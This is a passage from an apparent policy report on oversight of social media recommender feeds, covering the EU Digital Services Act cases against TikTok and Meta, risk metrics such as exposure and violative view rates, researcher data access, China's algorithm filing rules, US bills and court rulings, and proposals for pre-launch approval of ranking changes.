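The DSA already has a weak form of rotation, since a firm must stop auditing a platform after ten years in a row. A shorter limit would give firms less reason to please a client to keep its business. But EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and all three belong to the group that advises silence during investigations, so moving a platform from one to another might change little. Rotation would also give a platform an excuse to drop a critical firm. At a minimum, a new auditor should have to report whether the platform has fixed each problem the previous auditor found.

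Public funding goes further because the auditor's income might no longer depend on the client's approval. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If a regulator chose the auditor and billed the platform, the platform could not punish a harsh opinion by hiring someone else. The regulator would need enough technical knowledge to choose well, and it might prefer auditors who agree with its view of a case.

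There is a reasonable case for introducing standards gradually. Nobody has yet established the best way to measure a feed's effect on elections or mental health, and platforms could learn to game a fixed test adopted too early. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards may not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms. Chapman also sees value in early experiments, if people compare the results and learn from them. Holznagel goes further and considers some disagreement between auditors useful, like the differing first rulings that courts may give on a new law.

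This argument is strong for systemic risk, but it does not justify waiting on simpler matters. Auditors can decide whether a user's choice of feed should last, and publish the number of accounts they tested, without more years of experiments. The Commission could also tell auditors now whether they may skip duties that it is investigating. Changing who appoints the auditor would probably require amending the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* announces a call for evidence for an evaluation of the law, where critics of the audits can formally propose such an amendment.

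## TikTok's For You feed and what platform data show

KPMG, TikTok's auditor, gave no opinion in 2024 on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. In 2026, the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and one against Meta. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, which a company can answer after inspecting the Commission's evidence and before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

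### The findings of 2026

| Date | Service | What the Commission objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design |
| 24 July | TikTok | Public accounts for minors |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the February case against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feed, which the Commission said could put users in "autopilot mode". The Commission said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and said parental controls required time and skill from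 parents.

The Commission made a similar case against Meta in July. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission singled out infinite scroll and autoplay and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's.

The July findings on TikTok are about minors as creators rather than viewers. Minors can make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account may see their videos. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok should show minors' videos by default only to users they have accepted, and should stop recommending those videos in the For You feed.

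The November findings deal with the recommendations themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials told reporters they had deliberately studied only legal videos that followed TikTok's own rules, from trends such as "SkinnyTok" and "what I eat in a day". The officials believed this was the first enforcement action by any regulator against a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

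The Commission also said TikTok's tools for getting out of a rabbit hole don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the system gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

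Dropping viewing time as a signal would be a drastic change. When Mosnar and colleagues audited TikTok in 2025, watching videos influenced the feed more than anything else their accounts did. A good argument for the change is that someone with an eating disorder may be unable to look away from dieting videos even if they don't want more of them. But likes can also lead to repetition, and the Commission has not published a test showing how much the change would help.

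The Commission has published little about its own tests either. Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They kept the methods secret so that platforms could not game them. TikTok can check this evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether the 20,000 videos came from typical feeds or extreme ones. That matters less for the legal case than it would for a scientific paper, because the Commission only has to establish that TikTok failed to assess the risk of rabbit holes diligently or to take reasonable and effective measures against it, not how many teenagers fall into them.

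TikTok rejects the accusations. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In November it said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented how the platform works (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). The Commission has yet to decide whether TikTok broke the law and which design changes it must make. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine of 6% of annual sales could be around $11 billion. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, separately from the July findings.

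### How TikTok rated the risk

TikTok's 2025 risk report follows a common method. The company judges how bad a harm would be (severity) and how likely it is (probability), and combines the two into an inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. It then takes its safeguards into account and arrives at a residual risk. Isola lists the ratings for "Online Engagement Risks", the category that includes rabbit holes:

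| Step | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | Medium |

TikTok calls the rabbit-hole problem "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows its rules. But the ratings above cover a broader category that also includes excessive use, comparing oneself with others and, for minors, dangerous challenges. If TikTok got better at removing dangerous challenges while the rabbit-hole problem got worse, the overall rating could stay the same. The category also has a single rating for minors and adults, although TikTok describes their risks separately.

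The report has the same weakness on fundamental rights. TikTok also rates the residual risk there "Medium", but the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) found no substantive information about the assessment behind that rating, so readers can't check the severity or likelihood of the risk.

The step from inherent to residual risk is important because it is a claim that the safeguards work. To justify it, TikTok would have to show that fewer people are harmed with the safeguards than without them, or that the harm is less severe. FTI's audit of X found a similar gap. X had lowered its risk scores without connecting the lower scores to particular safeguards.

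### What dispersion is meant to do

TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is "dispersion", which means it tries to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on allowed themes that may become a problem with repeated viewing. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists some of the themes from the 2025 report: borderline extreme dieting and fitness, nudity and sexual activity involving adults, and "mental health narratives".

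TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. Isola quotes only a statement that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether dispersion allows two dieting videos in a row or ten, or whether TikTok looks beyond the current session when applying it.

TikTok cites video removals as evidence for the "Medium" rating. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after user reports. These figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. For example, they don't measure how many permitted videos about losing weight a teenager watches.

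The removal figures are hard to interpret even for banned videos. A rise could mean that TikTok was catching more of them, that people were uploading more, or that users were reporting more.

### A control group without the protection

TikTok once had much better evidence, from a holdout group of its own users. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the holdout, citing Bloomberg's report about a confidential TikTok document. TikTok reportedly wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

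Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in the last two weeks of his life, an average of 540 a day. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, while almost 10% did break them. Perfect enforcement of the rules would therefore still have left about 88% of the videos in these two categories in his feed.

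One case can't show whether the new version would have protected him, or that the videos caused his death. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether the new version reduced repeated exposure in general. The EU risk report lacks this kind of evidence. The review also shows that TikTok can reconstruct a user's feed and classify it by theme.

*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two US senators asked TikTok in August 2026 why it had put minors in control groups. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest heavily in safety and in removing content that breaks its rules. That reply doesn't address the permitted videos that made up most of this user's feed.

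A company can defensibly withhold an untested safety feature from some users for a short time, since the feature might not work or might do harm. That justification is much weaker if the test is meant to measure engagement, or once the company has good evidence that the feature protects people. A stopping rule like the one in the 2020 election study would have required TikTok to check for harm during the test and end it early if the difference between the groups was large.

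### Why the number of people using a tool is not enough

TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is roughly 1.5% of its EU users. The figure doesn't distinguish people avoiding videos about self-harm from people avoiding television spoilers, or show whether the filters caught what they wanted to avoid.

Comparing people who use the filter with people who don't would not help much in judging whether it works, because the two groups differ to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teenagers who use the filter see 30 dieting videos a week and other teenagers see 10. The filter would look useless or worse, but its users might have turned it on because they had been seeing 60.

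New York State's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that in 2023 the company ran an experiment in which it gave thousands of users, including children, a fake version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. These users had asked for a reset, but their feeds allegedly did not change. Novak Jones (2026) writes in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that TikTok is accused of comparing the groups' time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager had objected internally that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature about transparency and control.

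TikTok replied that it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world, and it has broadly denied New York's claims in court. If the allegations are true, the comparison was statistically sound because everyone in it had wanted the tool, but it deceived people who may have been trying to escape harmful videos. TikTok could have learned something similar without giving anyone a fake tool by inviting a random half of its users to try the real one, then comparing everyone it had invited with everyone it hadn't. The lawsuit also alleges that the real tool changed recommendations only temporarily, which matches the Commission's finding that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

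Company documents from other US lawsuits show that TikTok has also measured the effects of its screen-time tools. Its leaders initially accepted these tools on the condition that they cut time on the app by no more than 5%, according to Chapman and Steinberg. As in Facebook's dispute over reshares, a guardrail metric was used to limit how much a safety change could reduce engagement. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than about 242 minutes a day on TikTok, and 5% of 242 minutes is about 12 minutes. One expert for the plaintiffs reports that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

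The same documents contain the indicators that the Commission accused TikTok of disregarding. Internal studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok labelled more than six hours of use a day "objective harmful usage" and put the top 1% of users in that category. The documents are limited as evidence about Europe because many are undated, some cover only American users, and most of those made public so far support the plaintiffs' arguments. Still, they are evidence that such measurements are practical.

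A list of safety tools can reveal little about whether minors use them. Meta's documents show that the company correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. Chapman and Steinberg report that few minors at either company adopted key safety tools such as screen-time limits and parental controls, and adoption rates were often below 2%.

Regulators have also begun to summarise what platforms report. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on outside research. If the Board only collects the risks and measures companies describe, its overview will have the same gaps as their reports.

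### What the public figures count

Platforms also publish much other data, mostly about breaches of their rules. In the first half of 2025, TikTok removed more than 27 million pieces of content in the EU and put its accuracy at 99.2%, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* cites a later report that gives 112 million removals and 178 million EU users. The roughly fourfold increase in removals does not necessarily reflect an equal change in the feed's danger or the moderators' performance, because the later report also covers more comment removals, which could account for much of the increase.

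"Accuracy" here means the share of removals that were correct. It does not measure how much banned content TikTok missed. If a platform hosts 1,000 banned videos and removes 100 videos, 99 of them correctly, its accuracy is 99% even though 901 banned videos are still up.

The DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in 2023, collects the explanations that platforms must give when they restrict a user's content or account. It holds billions of entries, but it doesn't show how many people had seen each post or how many posts the platform left alone. It covers some ranking decisions, since platforms must also explain when they demote a post for breaking their rules. Dispersion probably doesn't appear in it, because the videos it spaces out are permitted.

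YouTube's violative view rate is more informative, because it counts views instead of videos:

violative view rate = views of videos that break the rules ÷ all views

YouTube estimates its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, by having reviewers check a sample of views. The first rate it published, in 2021, was 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Meta estimates "prevalence" in much the same way for each type of violation. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, its estimate was 0.07–0.08% of views in the first quarter of 2025.

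Both rates can change when a platform changes its rules. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, so some posts no longer counted as violations even if people saw them just as often. The rates are also averages, so they don't show how views of banned content are distributed among users. Suppose everyone on a platform watches 10,000 videos a month and 0.1% of all views are of banned videos. If these views are spread evenly, each person sees ten banned videos a month. If they all go to 1% of users, each of those users sees 1,000, a tenth of everything they watch.

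Meta also publishes reports on the most widely viewed posts, links and websites in Facebook's US feed. These lists can't reveal rabbit holes, which consist of many different posts that each have a modest audience. A million teenagers could each see a hundred dieting videos without any of the videos making the list. The reports also divide views by source, such as friends, groups and recommended accounts that the user doesn't follow. This breakdown comes closest to measuring the recommender system, but it shows only what share of views come from recommendations, not whether recommended posts are worse than the rest.

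| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Does it show the recommender system's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | Items taken down | Nothing | No |
| DSA Transparency Database | Decisions to restrict content or accounts | Nothing | No, though it includes some demotions |
| Violative view rate (YouTube) | Views of videos that break the rules | All views | No, it combines recommendations, searches and links |
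| Prevalence (Meta) | Views of one type of violation | All views | No, for the same reason |
| Widely viewed content (Meta) | Views of the most popular items | Views in Facebook's US feed | Partly, through the share of views that came from recommendations |

### Figures that would show the feed's effect

To test dispersion, TikTok would have to measure what each user sees. For every user and theme, it could calculate:

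exposure = views of videos on the theme ÷ all the user's views that week

TikTok could then publish median exposure and the figures for the most exposed 10%, 1% and 0.1% of users, separately for minors and adults. This would reveal a small group with very high exposure, which an average hides, without identifying anyone, as long as the groups were large enough. TikTok must already have models that recognise these themes, since dispersion depends on them, but someone would need to check their accuracy against human judgments.

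A measure of repetition also needs care. Here are two feeds of twelve videos, where D is a dieting video and O is anything else:

| Feed | Share about dieting | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| D D D D D D O O O O O O | 50% | 6 |
| D O D O D O D O D O D O | 50% | 1 |

A company that reported only the longest run of dieting videos could claim great success for the second feed, even though a user would see just as many of them in total. It should therefore publish both the longest run and the total, and track them for weeks rather than for one session. To test the "not interested" button, it could count how many of the next 100 recommendations resemble the rejected video, then repeat the count a week or two later.

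None of this separates the feed's influence from the user's own interests. For that, the company needs to compare versions of the feed among randomly chosen users. It could use the option without profiling, which Article 38 of the DSA already requires. People who switch to that option by themselves may be unusual, so the company would have to assign consenting users to it at random. The results might look like this (invented figures):

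| Version of the feed | Dieting videos as a share of views, for the user at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|
| Personalised, without dispersion | 45% |
| Personalised, with dispersion | 30% |
| Without personalisation | 2% |

TikTok could truthfully report that dispersion had cut heavy exposure by a third, and the Commission could truthfully reply that personalisation still made heavy exposure fifteen times as high. Both figures are relevant because the first measures the safeguard's effect and the second measures the remaining problem. To avoid withholding protection from people at risk, the company could simulate the version without dispersion by recording what the older ranking would have recommended, without showing those recommendations to anyone.

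Dispersion is supposed to change people's exposure to these videos, so TikTok can test this safeguard without first settling how much the videos harm people. Exposure is not the same as harm, since some people find videos about depression comforting.

### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA could allow outsiders to make some of these measurements. Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet certain conditions can get a platform's publicly accessible data, such as posts and their view counts. This data doesn't show which users were shown which videos in the For You feed. To get internal data, vetted researchers have to apply under Article 40(4).

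A delegated act setting out detailed rules for access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the platform's home country makes the decision. For TikTok, Meta, YouTube and X, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It checks, among other things, that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and needs the data requested. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Any such request must include an alternative.

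The act's examples of what researchers may request include individual users' histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests on new features. A team could therefore ask for the distribution of exposure to dieting videos, or for TikTok's own tests of dispersion.

The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so even one made on the first day might not have reached a platform as a formal request until late February 2026. Any studies based on internal data have had little time to produce results. Researchers must also know what to ask for, which was a problem in the 2020 election study because Meta's staff tended not to volunteer information. Platforms now have to publish an overview of the data they hold, which should help if it is detailed enough. Article 40 covers existing data but not new experiments.

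Access to public data is the older and simpler kind of access, and it has already led to disputes. In 2025, according to the law firm Matheson, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached its duty to give researchers access. It made the same preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram that October.

The case against X is further along, with a €120 million fine in December 2025 for blocking researchers, a misleading verification badge and an inadequate advertising database. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, such as by scraping, and the Commission found that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X then had 90 working days to submit an action plan on researchers' access and the advertising database. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the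 Commission approved a plan in mid-July.

The approval is based on what X has promised to do. Researchers can test whether X keeps its promises by applying again and recording how many requests it accepts, how long it takes and whether the data are complete. Even if X keeps every promise on public data, researchers will still need to apply under Article 40(4) to find out which posts its feed showed to which users.

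## China's algorithm filings and proposals in the United States and Europe

EU and UK law let a platform launch a new ranking without outside approval. China makes companies register their recommender systems with the government. American lawmakers have turned to lawsuits, disclosure and limits on children's feeds. Some scholars want regulators to approve algorithms the way they approve medicines. A fair test of each approach is whether it would have caught a harmful ranking change, such as Facebook's in 2018, before it reached all users.

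### China's filing system

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to personalised feeds, search filters and the systems that assign work to couriers, among others. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Chinese regulations from 2018 use these terms for services such as forums, microblogs, short video and live streaming, so any large feed would count.

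The procedure has four steps:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company submits its name, the type of algorithm and its use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
2. If the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it, issue a number and publish the entry.
3. The company displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information.
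4. If any of the filed information changes, the company updates the file within 10 working days of the change.

A feed can therefore run for eight weeks before it has a filing number. At registration, the rules require the regulator to check only that the file is complete, not that the algorithm is safe. The first list, published in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but gave only short descriptions of how they worked, without weights or test results. A change like Facebook's would have required an update only if it altered something in the file, and the company could have submitted the update two weeks after launch.

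The 2022 rules require a separate, earlier security assessment but leave the details to other regulations. Under the 2018 regulations, a company assesses itself and submits the report before it launches a new service or function, or before it adopts technology that greatly changes the service's power to influence opinion or mobilise people. This could cover a major new ranking model. But the assessment mostly covers whether the company verifies users' identities, keeps logs and can stop illegal information, so a company could pass without measuring how its ranking affects users.

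Article 8 comes closest to regulating harmful ranking. Under it, companies must regularly check their models, data and results, and may not use models that lead users to addiction or excessive spending. A separate article forbids using recommendations to lead minors into online addiction. The rules also encourage companies to remove duplicates and scatter similar items, much like TikTok's dispersion. The rules do not define addiction or set a level of use that counts as too much, so a company could not tell from the text whether a test result was bad enough to stop a launch.

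The fine for breaking Article 8 is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and applies only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The regulator can also suspend updates to the service, which would hurt a large platform far more.

### Enforcement and public opinion

Most of the known enforcement has dealt with feeds already in use. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and three other agencies ran a campaign against algorithm abuses. They told platforms to stop pushing very similar content that gets users hooked and manipulating trending lists. In September 2025, the CAC announced penalties for Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Weibo because their trending lists carried too much celebrity gossip and other trivia. The lists were public, so the regulator could find the problem without a filing.

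The Internet Society of China, an industry body, has also issued the *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025). It is a "group standard", which companies adopt voluntarily, and it took effect on 24 December 2025.

Control of public opinion is one of the system's main aims. Services must file if they can influence opinion, regardless of their risk to people's health. Companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and display suitable material prominently on front pages and in trending searches. They may carry news only from sources within a range set by the state. Another article forbids them to use algorithms to influence online opinion by hiding information or manipulating rankings. Combined with the other articles, this ban mainly stops companies from promoting views the state has not approved, though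 Western critics of platforms might welcome it on its own.

This makes it hard to copy only part of the Chinese system. A register of algorithms and a duty to test for compulsive use would be useful anywhere. But a Chinese official who examines a ranking for addiction can also examine it for political content, and the law gives the official no reason to separate the two reviews.

### American bills

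No federal law in the United States requires a safety check on feeds. Congress is considering several bills, and some states have passed their own laws.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Accountability Act (federal) | Reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injury or death | Introduced in November 2025; in committee in June 2026 |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (federal) | Access for approved researchers; public descriptions of ranking | Introduced in December 2025 and sent to committee |
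| Filter Bubble Transparency Act (federal) | Disclosure of algorithm use and a way to avoid it | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 |
| Minnesota's disclosure law | Publication of ranking signals and user experiments | Passed in 2024; no ruling on a court challenge by late April 2026 |
| California's SB 976 | Parental consent for personalised feeds for minors | Passed in 2024; companies are appealing a refusal to block it |

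The U.S. Senate's *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), introduced by Republican John Curtis and Democrat Mark Kelly, is the only one of these proposals to include testing in a duty of care. A platform with at least a million registered users would have to take reasonable care in the "design, training, testing, deployment, operation, and maintenance" of any algorithm that ranks content using personal data. The duty covers bodily injury or death that the company could reasonably foresee and that is at least partly due to the algorithm. It does not apply to chronological feeds or the first page of search results. KJZZ (2025) reports that two House members introduced the same bill. PolicySoup's tracker page, *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), listed the Senate version as still in committee.

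The bill would be enforced through lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A company that failed to take reasonable care would lose that protection, and injured people or their families could sue for damages. Regulators would not see test results before launch, so the bill could prevent a harmful change only if the company feared being sued.

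That fear could also discourage testing. If a test shows that a new ranking sends more self-harm videos to vulnerable teenagers, the result is evidence that the company could foresee an injury. A company that never tested would have less to hand over in court. But because the bill lists testing as part of reasonable care, a jury could hold the failure to test against the company. The incentive to test would depend on how courts applied "reasonable care" in the first few cases.

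The bill would not have covered most of the effects of Facebook's 2018 change, such as angrier political parties and nastier headlines, because they are not bodily injuries. Its protection for free speech also has an odd gap, because it forbids "the Commission" to enforce the duty based on anyone's viewpoint, but private plaintiffs would be the ones enforcing it.

Plaintiffs are already suing without the bill. In *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let 2,400 social media addiction lawsuits go ahead without ruling on whether Section 230 blocks them.

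### Disclosure and compulsory holdouts

Under the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, researchers would apply to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and platforms would have to cooperate with approved projects, according to *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). The bill would also protect researchers who collect public data automatically, if they respect users' privacy, and require platforms to publish descriptions of their ranking algorithms. A summary of an earlier version (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2023) gives more detail about these descriptions, which would have been due twice a year and covered each algorithm's objective and how the company assesses new products. The information on product assessment could have revealed that a company launches products without checking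 them for harm, though only after some had launched.

Minnesota's law requires companies to disclose more about their own tests. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to explain how it assesses content quality and users' stated preferences, and how much weight it gives these assessments in ranking. The platform must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how the experiment affected users' viewing of content that they call low quality, that goes against their stated preferences or that breaks the platform's rules.

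Under such a law, Facebook would have had to describe its three tests of the 2018 points system. But the law sets no deadline for publishing after an experiment, and a company that never measured these effects might argue that it had no results to report. The important experiments would also be easy to miss among tens of thousands of others.

The law also requires usage figures, including time spent, for the top 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% of accounts. TikTok's published safety figures lack this kind of detail, which would help outsiders see how heavily the most active accounts use the platform.

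NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, is suing to overturn the law. It argues that the law forces companies to publish views they would not otherwise express, makes them give away trade secrets, and lets the state put pressure on their editorial choices. MediaPost reported that Minnesota agreed to delay enforcement against the group's members. As of 29 April, the judge had not yet ruled (MPR News, 2026).

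A later bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), would require platforms to test every change to a recommender system's design against a holdout group that keeps the old version for at least 12 months. Each year, platforms would publish how the two groups compared on "long-term user value", meaning what people say they want on reflection, and pay an independent auditor to check the figures.

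A holdout would address the main weakness of short tests, which Facebook's experiment with its "quality terms" exposed. But it runs alongside the full launch, so everyone outside the holdout group would already have the change. If dozens of changes shared one group, the results would not show which one caused the harm. When the change is a safety fix, a holdout also keeps some people on a more dangerous feed, as TikTok's did. The bill lets the state exempt changes that prevent immediate harm, provided they do not increase engagement or revenue. That condition seems too strict, since a safety fix that also pleases users deserves the same exemption.

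The Filter Bubble Transparency Act has advanced furthest of the three federal bills. *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2026) describes a requirement that platforms tell users about ranking algorithms and let them see content that a "secret algorithm" has not selected. Users could leave a harmful feed, but they would have to notice the harm first.

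### Children's feeds and free speech

California's SB 976 takes a more direct approach by barring companies from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with an exception for posts from creators the viewer has asked to see. Companies must let parents limit time on such a feed, with a default of one hour a day. The ban currently applies only when the company knows that a user is a minor, but from 1 January 2027 companies must assess users' ages under state regulations. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

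Children whose parents do not consent would not be exposed to harmful changes in personalised ranking, whether or not anyone had tested those changes. Adults and children whose parents consent would get no protection. The alternative feed also has risks. In the 2020 election study, for example, adults saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed.

The companies say such laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" influence all its feeds, so California cannot restrict them. But the Court had expressly left open whether a platform also expresses itself through an algorithm that responds only to how users behave.

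Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California addressed that case on 5 August 2026 in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which refused to block the law while Meta, TikTok and Google challenge it. In his view, the companies' supposed message amounts to "we think you will find this interesting", but a predictive model selects what "this" is. People choose to maximise engagement, but he did not accept that this choice expresses anything. He treated content moderation differently because a rule against hate speech conveys a moral judgment, and the law leaves companies free to apply such rules.

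Judge Davila's description of the personalised feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests is doubtful. Facebook staff decided that a long comment was worth 30 likes, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed showed people political tweets they did not want. The judge could still be right about the law, because a feed that distorts users' interests does not necessarily convey a message.

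His distinction between moderation and personalisation is also harder to draw in practice than in the ruling. He described moderation as a filter that runs before ranking, but platforms also apply their standards during ranking, by demoting posts that may break the rules. A company could make its feed look more expressive, and so harder to regulate, by building more of its own values into its ranking score.

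Other courts have blocked laws on social media design. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs, algorithms and features that platforms know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) quotes the court's view that the law prohibited "a substantial amount of protected speech". In February 2026 another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

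These rulings are preliminary, and MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California's case is now before the Ninth Circuit. For now, the rulings favour rules about personal data over rules about harm. Arkansas's ban, the closest of these laws to a general prohibition on harmful ranking, failed. An American safety review would therefore be easier to defend in court if it measured something like use after midnight than if it judged which posts were too hostile.

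The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* forbids large platforms from showing children aged 15 or younger a feed based on their personal information, even if a parent has agreed to the account. It also bans infinite scroll and autoplay for these children. After a new user has spent 25 hours on the service, the platform must estimate the user's age and treat the user as a child unless it is at least 80% confident that they are 16 or older. According to KAXE (2026), NetChoice urged the governor to veto the bill on First Amendment grounds.

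### European plans

The European Commission is planning a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law aimed at manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors. Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the Commission's text, so new duties are probably years away.

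Consumer law could fill a gap in the DSA, whose risk duties apply only to the largest services. If a law banned autoplay by default, for example, a company would know before launch that it could not ship the feature. A change to ranking weights is harder to catch this way because it doesn't alter the interface. A law would have to ban certain ranking signals, such as minors' viewing time, or require a test.

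The DSA also requires the Commission to evaluate the law by 17 November 2027. A modest amendment would considerably improve oversight of feeds. It could define how large a ranking change must be to require an assessment before launch, and make companies send the assessment to the Commission in advance instead of only on request. If that rule had applied to TikTok Lite, the Commission would have received the assessment, or noticed that it was missing, before the rewards reached any users.

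### Approval on the model of medicines

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that would have to approve some algorithms before release. The case for applying this to feeds is that it would shift the burden of proof to the platform. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a platform can launch a feed and leave outsiders to prove harm with data the platform controls. That can take years, and some harms, such as a suicide, cannot be undone. Requiring approval would also give staff who raise concerns more power inside the company, because an unanswered question could delay a launch.

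A practical objection to review before release is that feeds change every day. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. Kuaishou's AI system produced ten launchable changes in three weeks, a rate of more than 170 a year. If each change waited ten months for review, over 140 from this one system would be waiting at any time.

Regulators could require approval only for large changes. The FDA similarly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without a new application. A platform might, for example, get permission to count a comment as anywhere from 5 to 10 likes. The threshold for requiring approval would have to apply to the total change since the last approval, because eight increases of 10% would more than double a comment's weight.

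But unlike a pill, whose ingredients stay the same, a feed also changes when nobody edits it, because its ranking model keeps learning from new behaviour. That is probably how the celebrity bedtime clips came to increase late-night use. An approval based on last month's test might therefore be weak evidence that this month's feed is safe.

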